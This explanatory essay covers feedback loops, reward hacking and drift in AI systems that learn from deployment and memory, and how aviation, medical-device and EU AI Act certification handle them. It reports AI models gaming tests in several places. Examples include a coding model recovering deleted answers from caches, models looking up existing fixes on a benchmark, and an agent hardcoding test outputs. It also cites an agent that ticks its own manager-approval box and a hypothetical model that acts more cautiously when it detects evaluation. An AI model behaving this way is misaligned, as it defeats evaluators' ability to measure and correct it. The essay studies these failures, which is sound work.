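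Monitoring works in simulations too. During the simulated training of Composer 2, Cursor noticed that the model had begun to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, or to use only the terminal and none of its other tools. Cursor found more elaborate workarounds in a later model, Composer 2.5. When asked to rebuild a feature that had been deleted from a program, the model recovered part of the answer from a leftover cache file. In another task, it decompiled Java bytecode, a program's compiled form, to reconstruct the missing code. Cursor discovered both workarounds with automated monitoring tools, so it didn't have to rely on the score to detect them.

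In a simulation, evaluators can also remove the opportunity to cheat and run the same tasks again, which is impossible with live customers. Cursor did this with SWE-bench Pro, a public coding benchmark. Its audit found that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max had looked up the existing fix in 63% of the tasks it solved. When Cursor sealed the record of past code changes and restricted internet access, Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5's fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. These results support Cursor's point that a benchmark score alone can hide cheating, and they show that a controlled test can measure how much the cheating raised the scores.

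Cursor's publications don't establish whether simulated or real-time training exposes reward hacking sooner. A developer could test this by building the same known flaw into a simulated reward and a real-time one and comparing how long each takes to reveal it. The answer probably depends on the flaw. Users quickly notice when a tool doesn't work, but they may be satisfied for months with code that contains a security hole or becomes hard to maintain, and training would keep rewarding that code during this time.

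The delay is likely to grow even for ordinary feedback. Jackson and colleagues expect coding agents to work on longer tasks and receive user feedback only every few hours or less often. The feedback will be clearer, because users will be judging finished work. But if feedback takes six hours to arrive and Cursor releases a new version every five hours, the feedback concerns a model no longer in use. Learning from an older version's data makes training harder, and Jackson and colleagues think it also increases the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Cursor would then have to choose between updating less often and learning from out-of-date feedback.

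## Language-model agents that learn from context and memory

Even with frozen weights, an agent's outputs can return to it through its context window, its saved notes, and the files, accounts and websites it works on. If *Mₙ* stands for everything outside the weights that the agent can draw on in round *n*, and *xₙ* for the task, then

*yₙ* = *f*(*Mₙ*, *xₙ*),  *Mₙ₊₁* = *U*(*Mₙ*, *xₙ*, *yₙ*).

Here *f* is the frozen model and *U* is the rule by which an output *yₙ* feeds back into the model's later input, for instance through software that saves notes or a customer who replies. A snapshot evaluation measures *f* for one value of the memory *M*, which is often empty. Whether an early error grows depends on *f* and *U* together.

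### In-context reward hacking

Cursor's model learned to exploit its reward through retraining, which changed its weights. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) describes a form of reward hacking that needs no retraining. The model gets better at pursuing a stated or implied objective from one round to the next, and causes harmful side effects as it does so.

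"Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking" distinguishes two processes. In output refinement, the agent improves on its own earlier outputs. An agent told to increase engagement on Twitter, for example, may retrieve its previous tweets and make the next ones more controversial, which raises both engagement and toxicity. In policy refinement, the agent changes its overall approach. Suppose a booking form rejects an agent's request because a manager hasn't approved it, and the agent ticks the approval box itself on the next attempt. A test with a single attempt would record only the failed booking.

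Both effects increased with more rounds of feedback. According to Pan and colleagues' slides, *Feedback Loops with LLMs Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, neither larger models nor better prompts solved the problem, partly because people forget to state safety constraints and models don't always follow them. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) studied a loop in which one model revises a text to raise its score from another model, and found less reward hacking with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5. The two findings are compatible if better models reduce the problem without removing it. The problem persists in newer models. When *COBALT* (2026) gave coding models incorrect test results, even the latest ones often changed their code to fit those results, although they could not alter the tests.

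Pan and colleagues made three recommendations to evaluators:

- run more cycles of feedback;
- simulate more than one kind of feedback loop;
- inject unusual observations, because an agent may behave well until something unexpected happens.

If harm builds up, testing over more cycles will reveal more of it. But the research on coding agents shows that a rise in measured harm doesn't identify its cause.

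### When the score improves and the program doesn't

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* analysed thousands of runs with three frontier models and five agent configurations. The agents repeatedly rewrote a program to raise its score on public tasks, and the researchers also ran each program on held-out tasks that the agents never saw. On KernelBench, which tests speeding up code for graphics processors, 73.8% of optimisations improved the public score but not the held-out result. On ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm problems, 46.8% did. The share of reward hacking rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

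Feedback could explain this rise, but so could selection. Suppose every program an agent writes is equally good, and the public score differs from true quality by a random error with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the highest score among 10 unrelated programs will be about 1.5 points too high, and the highest among 100 about 2.5 points too high. The gap grows even though the agent uses no feedback from earlier programs. To rule this out, a researcher could have the agent write 100 programs independently, select the one with the highest public score, and check whether the step-by-step runs end with a larger gap.

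*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which selection clearly did harm. Its 30 tasks range from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. Visible tests check each feature separately, and hidden tests check combinations of the same features. On one task, an agent that had to write a C compiler stored the correct outputs for the visible test programs in a 2,900-line table, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier step of the same run had produced a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

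Across SpecBench, additional steps did not reliably close the gap, and the most severe cases often became worse. Deliberate cheating was rare. More often, features worked individually but failed when combined, as they might in an honest but unfinished program. The hidden tests are also harder, so some gap is likely from the first step. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) therefore suggests subtracting the starting gap. If the visible score is 20 points above the hidden score at the start and 30 points above it after 50 steps, only 10 points of the gap arose during those steps.

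More iteration can also coincide with less reward hacking. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) produced successive agents by rewriting the software around a model and used a grade to select among them. Reward hacking on 38 held-out combinations of task and context declined across generations, although the grade never measured it. Keeping the signal that agents saw while working separate from the signal used to select them may have helped, but the paper does not identify which rewrites caused the decline. Asking an agent to criticise its own work, a simpler remedy, cut reward hacking on KernelBench by 17 to 19 points in some cases, but it had no consistent effect on ALE-Bench and sometimes made reward hacking worse.

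### Memories that weaken refusals

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, use "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that leads to unintended or harmful behaviour. They let four parts of an agent change: its memory, its tools, its workflow (the sequence of steps it follows), and its weights, which are the only part that requires retraining to change.

In the main experiment on memory, a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds repairing software and summarised its attempts as strategies. Shao and colleagues then asked it for harmful code while those strategies were in its context.

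| | Before | After three rounds | After, with a warning about memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Successful attacks | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |

The warning told the agent to treat its memories as references and decide independently. It raised the refusal rate, but not to its original level. Since the agent had no memory in the "before" test, the comparison can't show whether the strategies weakened its refusals or whether any long passage about coding would have done so.

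Changing the workflow had a similar effect. After 20 rounds of automatic redesign to improve coding performance, an agent's refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the attack success rate rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The final workflow, which looked harmless, made three independent attempts and combined them. The combining step was biased toward detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a request for malicious code could also be the most dangerous.

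Shao and colleagues also found reward hacking in agents that learned from customer ratings. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a record of past actions and ratings followed by a new request. In one, an agent that had earned good ratings by reassuring patients advised a patient with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Leading models acted against the interests of users or the business in more than 60% of cases, and never did so without the memories. These were single-shot tests with handwritten memories, so a snapshot evaluation could reveal the failure once someone supplied the right memory.

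A customer-service simulation came closer to testing the loop. Shao and colleagues had an agent based on Qwen2.5-72B serve simulated customers for 100 rounds and gave it ten test queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60, when its safety collapsed. According to the logs, between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and begun to associate refunds with high ratings.

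This could be amplification, in which a refund earns a high rating, the rating leads to more refunds, and those earn more high ratings. But the rate is measured on ten queries, so each one moves it by ten points, and the explanation comes from reading the logs afterwards. Restarting the simulation many times from round 50, with and without that one high rating, would show whether the rating caused the change and how often it does so.

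### Three rounds with a contaminated memory

*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for memory misevolution, the gradual change in behaviour that follows repeated exposure to misleading memories. It has 108 advice cases covering 36 types of risk in seven domains: healthcare, mental health, finance, food safety, privacy, transport and customer service. Another 83 workflow cases use 20 simulated environments, such as email and online shopping.

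Each case starts with a pool of correct and misleading memories. The misleading ones are mostly accurate but leave out a warning or turn one good experience into a general rule, such as "coffee relieves headaches". The agent answers three rounds of related questions, and software adds each answer to the pool before the next round. In a second version, a simulated user also praises risky shortcuts and criticises cautious answers. Another model judges whether each answer shows the risk in question, and the attack success rate is the share of answers that do.

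The nine models in the study did badly from the start. In the first round of advice cases, with no defence, GPT-5 had the lowest rate at 49% and GPT-4o the highest at 89%. The averages of the nine models' individual results are:

| Cases | Biased feedback | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | no | 76.2% | 77.5% | 75.2% |
| Advice | yes | 76.2% | 84.2% | 85.5% |
| Workflow | no | 75.6% | 81.6% | 84.3% |
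| Workflow | yes | 74.5% | 85.6% | 90.1% |

The agent has not yet added anything to its memory in round 1, so failures in that round cannot come from a loop through memory. After that, advice failures stayed roughly level without biased feedback. Workflow failures rose, but they rose about as much in control runs without memory, so the rise is not evidence of amplification. Qwen3-32B's failure rate went from 78.3% to 89.2% without memory and from 77.1% to 89.2% with it, probably because the later questions were harder.

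In the advice cases, memory raised the attack success rate for all three models that had a control run, and the effect was largest in the first round. The increases in rounds 1, 2 and 3 were 35, 20 and 23 points for Qwen3-32B; 42, 19 and 15 points for Qwen3-Next-80B; and 40, 23 and 34 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With biased feedback, the effect of memory instead grew for Gemini, from 39 to 59 points, but not for the two Qwen models, whose attack success rates were already high and had little room to rise.

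Runs with and without biased feedback use the same questions, so harder questions cannot explain the difference between them. In the advice cases, the average difference was zero in round 1, 6.7 points in round 2 and 10.3 points in round 3. However, the simulated user gave a new push after every round. If each push added 6.7 points and lasted in full, the difference would have reached 13.3 points by round 3. The observed 10.3 points fits a loop multiplier of about 0.55, which means slightly more than half of each push survives to the next round. Three rounds are too few to establish that number, and rates near 100% can hide further growth. Still, the averages can be explained without a loop that amplifies its own errors.

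A safety instruction lowered the average failure rate in the advice cases from 76.2% to 55.5% in round 1, but had little effect on workflow cases by round 3. Xie and colleagues also gave agents a tool for correcting misleading memories. The average failure rate in the advice cases then fell to 38.3% in round 1 and was 35.4% in round 3, or 49.9% with biased feedback. Web search may account for some of this improvement, because agents with the tool could also search the web in the advice cases. In workflow cases, where they had only the correction tool, 75.7% of answers still failed in round 3.

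### Memory that grows without feeding back

Several other studies show that memories can change behaviour without any loop. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) stored personal preferences, such as impatience or a wish to save money, and gave agents tasks to which those preferences did not apply. Across eight models, the memories worsened the tool settings agents chose 38% to 83% of the time, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral memories.

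Harm can also increase over time because the tasks change. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email assistant on 1,867 messages from one mailbox at the energy company Enron before its collapse. Privacy violations and other unsafe replies accumulated whether or not the assistant had a memory, while the emails became more numerous and more sensitive.

To separate the two causes, they asked the agent the same 40 questions after every 200 interactions, once with a read-only copy of its memory and once with no memory. In simulated medical and university offices, violations due to memory still rose, to between 30% and 50% for memory systems that searched widely through old records. They stayed mostly between 10% and 20% for a system that favoured recent records. This stress test used questions that at least one system had previously failed, so these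 rates do not estimate how often violations occur in ordinary use.

Shuffling the interactions mostly preserved the upward trend, so the content of memory mattered more than its order of arrival. This is evidence that the trend came from accumulation, because a larger store contains more memories that an agent can retrieve in the wrong situation. The interactions came from a prepared stream, so an unsafe reply could not affect which messages arrived next.

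Al-Tawaha and colleagues conclude that a snapshot cannot capture memory safety. That is true of a test with an empty memory, but they detected the problem with a quasi-static evaluation, a series of tests with memories of different sizes. Such a series is sufficient as long as the test memories resemble those the agent will have in use. Those memories are hard to predict when the agent's own actions determine what it stores.

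Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how a mistake could persist through such a loop, a process they call error reproduction. An agent infers a faulty rule, acts on it, and later infers the same rule again from the record of those actions. Deleting the original rule does not remove this record or any rules already derived from it.

They compared agents that stored their rules with agents that wrote fresh guidance for each task and then discarded it. After ten rounds, they froze the memories and measured success on new tasks:

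| Model and tasks | Guidance discarded | Guidance stored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, simulated household | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout, online shop | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, simulated household | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, online shop | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Storing the guidance reduced success in every case. Earlier errors may have led to new ones, but the agents may also have kept using bad rules from earlier rounds. Another approach is to store less. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) found that selectively adding and deleting records improved performance by an average of 10 percentage points, because agents tend to repeat what they find in memory, including mistakes.

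Wang, Panaganti and Zhou define a coefficient for error reproduction as the probability that a new rule is faulty, given that an earlier faulty rule was in the agent's context when it produced the underlying records. They stress that this is not a growth factor. A growth factor would be the average number of new faulty rules that each faulty rule causes before someone removes it. Suppose a faulty rule passes its error to each new rule with probability 0.3. If its records contribute to two new rules, it causes 0.6 new faulty rules on average, and the error dies out. If they contribute to five, it causes 1.5, and the error spreads.

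### Repeated outputs that converge, cycle or part

*Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined a simpler loop, in which models paraphrased a passage 15 times, each time starting from the latest version. The models settled into a cycle of two wordings, so that each version resembled the one two rounds earlier. On a scale where 1 means an exact match with that earlier version, Llama 3 70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o 0.81 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86. The cycle persisted when the prompt or the model was changed at random.

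*Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (2025) found that whether repeated processing converged or kept exploring depended on the wording of the prompt. A result for one prompt is therefore weak evidence of how stable the same model is with another.

A model that gets stuck repeating a phrase is a clear case of self-reinforcement. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, measured the gap between the model's score for the repeated token and its score for the best alternative. In GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small, older models, this gap grew as the repetition continued and then levelled off, so each repetition made the next more likely, up to a limit. If there were only one alternative and the standard amount of randomness, the model would have a 12% chance of escaping at each step with a gap of 2, and a 0.25% chance with a gap of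 6.

Small differences can also remain hidden before they matter. *Chaos in reason* (2026) compared pairs of reasoning runs after a tiny change to the model's internal state. The two runs typically produced identical words at first, and the internal difference could even shrink. Once the runs chose different tokens, they quickly diverged. Because this change is sudden, the paper could not obtain a robust estimate of the largest Lyapunov exponent. An evaluator who watched only the first few hundred words might see no difference. Runs that diverge in wording can still reach the same answer.

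Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, used paired runs to test whether a disturbance lasts. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o mini in loops of 30 steps. Kaplanski inserted text into one run of each pair, left the other alone, and grouped the resulting texts by similarity. Even when neither run was disturbed, the two ended in different groups about 35% of the time, because a model chooses its words partly at random. Inserting about 40 tokens of relevant text raised this figure to 50%, and larger insertions raised it to about 67%, so the disturbance itself accounted for at most about 32 percentage points.

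Whether a run stayed away from its original group depended on how much text the loop kept. When it kept only the latest 12,000 characters, about 36% of runs left their original group after a 400-token insertion and were still outside it at the end. When it kept the full history, the figure was about 50% for the same insertion and 75% to 80% for a 1,500-token one. But the full history included the inserted text until the end, so these runs may have stayed away simply because the model kept rereading it, rather than because of a lasting change of state. The groups reflect topic and wording, so they don't show whether a run became less accurate or less safe.

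### Paired runs that could separate the causes

These studies contain most of the parts of an experiment that could tell amplification from a response to bad content. Kaplanski used untouched twins, Al-Tawaha and colleagues used fixed questions with read-only memories, and Xie and colleagues let answers return to memory. Put together, the experiment would work as follows:

1. Make two copies of an agent whose memories differ by one short note. One copy has a slightly wrong note, for example that customers who mention a competitor deserve a refund. The other has a harmless note of the same length.
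2. Let both work through the same series of tasks with simulated customers who react to what they do. Both save new memories as usual.
3. Run a second pair with the same starting memories and tasks, but freeze its memories.
4. After every round, give all four agents the same test questions in read-only mode, so that the test neither changes their memories nor gets harder.
5. Repeat everything many times with different random choices, and record the gap in failure rates between the wrong note and the harmless one, separately for each pair.

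Suppose the wrong note raises the failure rate by 4 percentage points at first. The results might then look like this:

| Gap in failure rate (points) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen memory | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Live memory, loop multiplier 0.7 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Live memory, loop multiplier 1.3 | 4.0 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 8.8 | 11.4 |

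If the live gap stays at the frozen level, the agent is only responding to the note, and a single-shot test with the same memory would have found the problem. If the gap shrinks, the loop is either correcting the error or adding other memories that reduce its effect. Only a growing gap suggests that the loop is amplifying the error. A snapshot evaluation would measure only the first column, which is the same in all three patterns.

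The live memories also get longer while the frozen ones don't, and Al-Tawaha and colleagues found that length matters even when the added notes are unrelated to the test. They added up to 20,000 tokens of routine developer notes on two platforms for agents with access to a user's files. The agents exposed passwords and other credentials more often in all seven combinations of model and platform. A third pair of agents would control for length. This pair would start with the same two notes, but their memories would grow as long as the live pair's by copying records from the runs with the harmless note, so the consequences of the wrong note could not enter them. The difference between this pair and the live pair would be due to the loop.

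The number of runs the experiment needs depends on random variation. If failure rates are near 20% and each run has one test question, 400 runs of each version would give the difference in failure rates a standard error of 2.8 percentage points, too large to detect a 4-point difference reliably. With 2,000 runs of each, the standard error would be about 1.3 points. Adding questions to each run helps less than adding runs, because all the answers in a run depend on the same memory. Researchers who measure how far two texts drift apart, rather than failure rates, would also have to subtract the drift between identical copies of the agent.

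If one high rating can change an agent as suddenly as in the refund simulation, a steadily growing average gap may mean that a few more runs collapse in each round while the rest stay normal. The researchers should therefore look at each run separately. They should also repeat the experiment with a more serious error in the note, because a loop that corrects small errors may still fail after a large one.

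They could finish by deleting the original note from the live memories and asking the test questions again. If the gap closes, the agent was still relying on the note. If it stays open, the error has survived in newer memories, and an operator could not correct the agent by deleting only the original note.

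## What certification rules require of systems that change

An agent with six months of memories, or a model retrained on its users' reactions, may behave differently from the version that passed its tests. Regulators have to decide how long they can rely on the original test results. Aviation authorities want learning to stop before a system enters service. The US Food and Drug Administration can approve planned changes to medical devices in advance, and the European Union's AI Act combines advance approval with monitoring.

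One imaginary system can test all these approaches. Its developer releases a new version every five hours, the fastest pace that Cursor reports for its coding model, and an outside reviewer examines the system once a month. A month has about 730 hours, so the system gets about 146 updates between reviews.

### Aviation: learning stops before service

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays the same in operation, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting during operation. The developer of learned AI has to establish before use that it is safe in all the conditions it will meet during its life. The developer may later train a new version on data from service, but each new version must go through safety assurance again.

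Nobody can qualify every version of an AI system that keeps learning, so assurance has to cover the learning process itself. The FAA treats this as a research topic and thinks it may need new regulations, for example on recurrent certification.

The five-hour system would count as learned AI if its developer froze each version before release, even though each version's users supply the training data for the next. The FAA's distinction depends on whether someone can test each version, and a system can meet that condition while being part of a feedback loop. According to the roadmap, the need for assurance limits how often a developer can update. If assuring one version took a week, the developer could release about four versions a month instead of 146. That would give reviewers time to examine each version, but it would not necessarily make the loop more stable. In the traffic example, training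 for longer between releases made a stable loop unstable.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) takes a similar position. Its current proposal, as the agency explains in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, does not permit continuous learning during operations in certified environments. Developers would train offline and introduce controlled, documented updates, and systems in service would be monitored for deviations. EASA wrote the proposal in response to the AI Act, and a second proposal is still needed to connect it to existing aviation rules. Neither this proposal nor the FAA's roadmap is binding law.

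EASA also limits the harm a mistake could cause. Its 2024 guidance initially accepts models trained on labelled examples, except at the two highest assurance levels, which cover failures with catastrophic or hazardous effects. Models that learn from unlabelled data may perform only functions whose failure would have minor effects. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft that extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to operations with no human present. A model trained by reinforcement learning need not keep learning in flight, because a developer can freeze it before installing it.

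A frozen component can still be part of an unstable loop, as the neural networks in climate models were. The FAA's roadmap suggests stress-testing the component extensively, then testing the system and the whole aircraft. Those later tests could reveal such a loop. Changes in the surroundings are still left to monitoring. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants how they will detect data drift and declining performance after deployment.

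### Medical devices: changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve future changes to a medical device together with the device itself. Congress created the legal basis in 2022. A manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, and changes that follow the approved plan need no new application. The FDA's guidance on AI devices, which it finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, recommends three parts:

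- **A description of the modifications** lists the specific changes, such as retraining on images from a new type of scanner, and explains whether people or software will make them.
- **A modification protocol** sets out how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, test it against criteria chosen in advance, and release the update.
- **An impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and what they do in combination.

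The guidance covers changes that software makes automatically, so it doesn't exclude continuous learning. But the FDA recommends that a plan include only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify. A plan that lets software adjust one alarm threshold within a tested range could qualify. A plan that lets software learn from future patients' data without set limits would be much harder to approve, because nobody could specify in advance what to test.

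A plan of this kind could authorise all 146 updates the five-hour system receives in a month at once, with an automatic test before each release. Whether that is safe depends on what the test compares. Suppose the system should refuse dangerous requests and currently refuses 95% of them. The developer tests each new version on a new random sample of 1,000 such requests and blocks it if it refuses significantly fewer than the previous version did. With samples of this size, a decline must be at least about 2 percentage points to be statistically significant.

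Now suppose each update lowers the true refusal rate by 0.2 points. Nearly every version passes, and the few that fail do so by chance, as some would even without a decline. After 146 updates, the refusal rate has fallen by about 29 points, to 66%. If the developer had compared each version with the originally approved one, the difference would have reached 2 points after ten updates, or about two days.

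If each update can change a quantity by at most *s*, then *n* updates can change it by up to *ns*. A month's 146 updates can therefore add up to 146*s* if they all push in the same direction, but typically add up to only about 12*s* if they are independent and random, because many cancel out. Training on a consistent reward tends to push in one direction, so the larger figure is the safer assumption. The FDA's request for an assessment of combined effects addresses this problem if the manufacturer includes that assessment in the tests for each release.

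The 2022 law also addresses drift from one product to the next. A manufacturer can often bring a device to market by showing that it is equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change control plan, the new device must be compared with the version from before the planned changes. Otherwise, each new device could be compared with one that had already drifted, and the changes could accumulate across products.

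### The EU AI Act: feedback, planned changes and monitoring

The European Union's 2024 AI Act applies its main requirements to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. If a high-risk system continues to learn after it goes on the market, Article 15 requires its developers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's future inputs. They must also mitigate any loops that remain. A recruitment system that learns from the careers of people it recommended would be a typical case, since it gets no data on how the people it rejected would have done.

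The provision on feedback loops covers only systems that continue to learn. The demand forecaster whose errors grew by a fifth every week had fixed weights, so the provision would not apply to a high-risk system built the same way. Such a system could still fall under another part of Article 15, which requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from interaction with people or other systems. Neither provision sets a numerical limit, such as a maximum loop multiplier, that developers would have to measure against.

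Under Article 43, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". For systems that continue to learn, changes to the system and its performance do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. As in the FDA's scheme, a lot depends on how specific the plan is. If the documentation for the five-hour system gives a range for its refusal rate, a reviewer can tell when the system has gone outside that range. But if the documentation describes only the retraining method, all 146 updates could follow the plan while performance declines.

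Article 72 requires providers to follow a monitoring plan under which they collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life and evaluate whether the system still complies. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the plan no longer has to follow a European Commission template. The Act sets no general deadline for detecting a decline in performance. Once a provider knows of a serious incident, it usually has up to 15 days to report it, and in that time the five-hour system could update 72 times.

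Most of these requirements have yet to take effect. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main high-risk rules, including Article 15. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. Under the amended *Article 113*, the postponement covers only the first three sections of the Act's third chapter. Articles 43 and 72 are outside these sections, so they formally apply from 2 August 2026. In practice they can have little effect yet, because the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk.

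Under the Act's transitional rule, according to Legal 500, a high-risk system already on the market before the application date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If the five-hour system went on sale in November 2027, each later update might be insignificant on its own, even if together they changed the design significantly. The rule would work as intended only if authorities compared the current design with the design on the application date.

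### How long an evaluation stays valid

In its January 2026 essay, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that evaluations expire once a model learns in deployment. An institute that reports on a model it has tested assumes that users will get the same model. If the model learns from its users, the report gradually becomes out of date. Besides the erosion of its refusals, the essay's imaginary assistant, CodeBot, could change in two other ways. It might pick up hacking techniques from security researchers who discuss them for good reasons. It might also learn to recognise formal, systematic questioning and behave more cautiously during tests than in ordinary use.

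The essay proposes four responses, none of them fully developed:

- drift bounds, which limit a model's distance from the tested version;
- logs of what the model learned from deployment;
- separate components for safety behaviour, which would stay fixed, and for learning;
- continuous certification, with regulators able to see the model's behaviour in real time.

For the five-hour system, a drift bound has the advantage that it limits total change instead of the change at each step. It can also be used to calculate how long a test result remains valid. Suppose a system must refuse at least 85% of dangerous requests and refuses 95%, a margin of *m* = 10 points. Suppose also that moving the weights by one unit can lower the rate by at most *K* = 2 points. The weights can then safely move *m*/*K* = 5 units. If no update moves them more than *s* = 0.1 units, the result is valid for at least

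*m*/(*Ks*) = 10/(2 × 0.1) = 50 updates,

or about ten days. Over a month the weights could move 14.6 units, almost three times the safe distance, so a monthly review would be too infrequent.

The weak point is *K*, because nobody knows how to calculate a useful worst-case value for a large language model, and a small change to some weights could matter more than a large change to others. A developer could instead measure behaviour directly by repeating the refusal test, but the result would cover only the kinds of request in the test. A bound also fails if every successful re-evaluation makes the current model the new reference. A system that moves 5 units before each review and passes every time could be 60 units from its original version after 12 reviews. A fixed minimum, such as 85%, prevents this cumulative drift for the behaviour it covers.

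Logs help investigators find the update that caused a harm, though they do not prevent it. Separating fixed and changeable components is currently difficult because the same weights encode both safety behaviour and capabilities, as the essay points out. Under continuous certification, a model that learns from its evaluations may learn to pass them. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping test conversations out of the training data and the agent's memory.

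The essay also considers checking whether the internal mechanisms behind refusal remain intact after each batch of updates. This could reveal damage before behaviour changes, but existing methods for finding them assume a fixed model.

The essay distinguishes between memory and weights. Someone can delete a stored document that causes harm, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. The distinction is real, but less helpful to regulators than it sounds. A developer who keeps old versions can restore one without editing any weights, though the model loses everything it has learned since. Deleting a memory may leave behind notes derived from it, as in the error reproduction that Wang, Panaganti and Zhou describe. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, a coding agent with stored strategies refused far fewer harmful requests although its weights had not changed,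 so a bound on weight drift would not have detected the difference.

Most deployed models still keep fixed weights, so for now it matters more whether rules for "learning" systems cover memory than whether they cover weight updates.

### The NIST proof

In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a mathematical proof that supports continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. The work behind it, *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026), concerns guardrails, the rules and filters that block forbidden requests. Attackers try to get past guardrails with carefully worded prompts, a practice called jailbreaking.

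Vassilev defines a checker *C*, a program that accepts a statement *T* only if it is true and comes with a proof *p* that the program can verify. The main theorem states that for every checker there is a true statement *T* about the forbidden prompts for which

*C*(*T*, *p*) ≠ 1 for every *p*,

where 1 means acceptance. The theorem assumes that prompts can be of any length, that computing power is unlimited and that every decision is a computation. A second version covers prompts of limited length and assumes far fewer guardrails than possible prompts.

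The proof adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Only finitely many programs have length *n* or less, but there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, so some forbidden prompts can be printed only by programs longer than *n*. Suppose a checker could verify this for some prompt *x*. A short program could then search through all prompts and proofs until it found such a case, and print that prompt. The program needs to store *n*, which takes only about log₂ *n* bits, so for large *n* the program is much shorter than *n*. It would therefore print a prompt that no program of its length can print, which is a contradiction.

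Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. NIST also announced that no finite set of guardrails is robust against all of them. This conclusion goes further than the theorem. The statement the checker cannot verify concerns the length of programs that print a prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful or whether a filter would stop it. A filter that blocks every prompt is a counterexample to the conclusion, because the theorem applies to it but no prompt gets through. Such a filter would be useless, but the proof doesn't define a useful system, so it cannot rule the filter out.

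The practical recommendations have better support from experience. Vassilev cites a large public competition in which attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time. To make attacks too expensive for attackers, NIST's announcement recommends constantly searching for new attacks, continuously updating guardrails, and preparing to limit damage and recover quickly.

The theorem has no bearing on stability, because it describes a fixed set of rules and does not include time, learning, drift or feedback. Returning to normal after a disturbance and resisting jailbreaks are separate abilities, and a system could have either one without the other. The theorem also does not show that updating guardrails helps, since each new set is also finite and the same result applies to it. Frequent updates also change the system, so a developer who updates guardrails every few hours has to check the combined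 effect of those updates like any other drift.

### Permissions that grow with evidence

Another proposal is to certify what a system may do and revise this permission as evidence accumulates. Bakirtzis, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth*, call this dynamic certification and compare it to the approval of new medicines, which often begins with narrow uses. A drone might first receive permission to fly over countryside in daylight. The regulator could add towns or night flights if the drone performs well, and restrict or withdraw the permission if its performance declines.

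Testing would begin with formal models and simulations, then move to controlled real settings where evaluators create situations in which the system is likely to fail, and finally to supervised use in its actual surroundings. This improves on a single test of the model alone because evaluators can watch how people, traffic and other machines react to the system. Starting with narrow permissions also limits the harm from anything the tests miss.

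Evidence about one version of the five-hour system may not apply to the next. Suppose the system completes 1,000 tasks an hour without a failure. After five hours, the 5,000 successes would show with 95% confidence that this version fails at most about once in 1,700 tasks. A month's record of 730,000 successes would support a limit of about one in 240,000, but only if all 146 versions were equally reliable. If the latest version failed once in 100 tasks and the others never failed, the monthly record would show an average of one failure in 14,600. A regulator who widened the permission because of that average would be relying on evidence from versions no longer in use.

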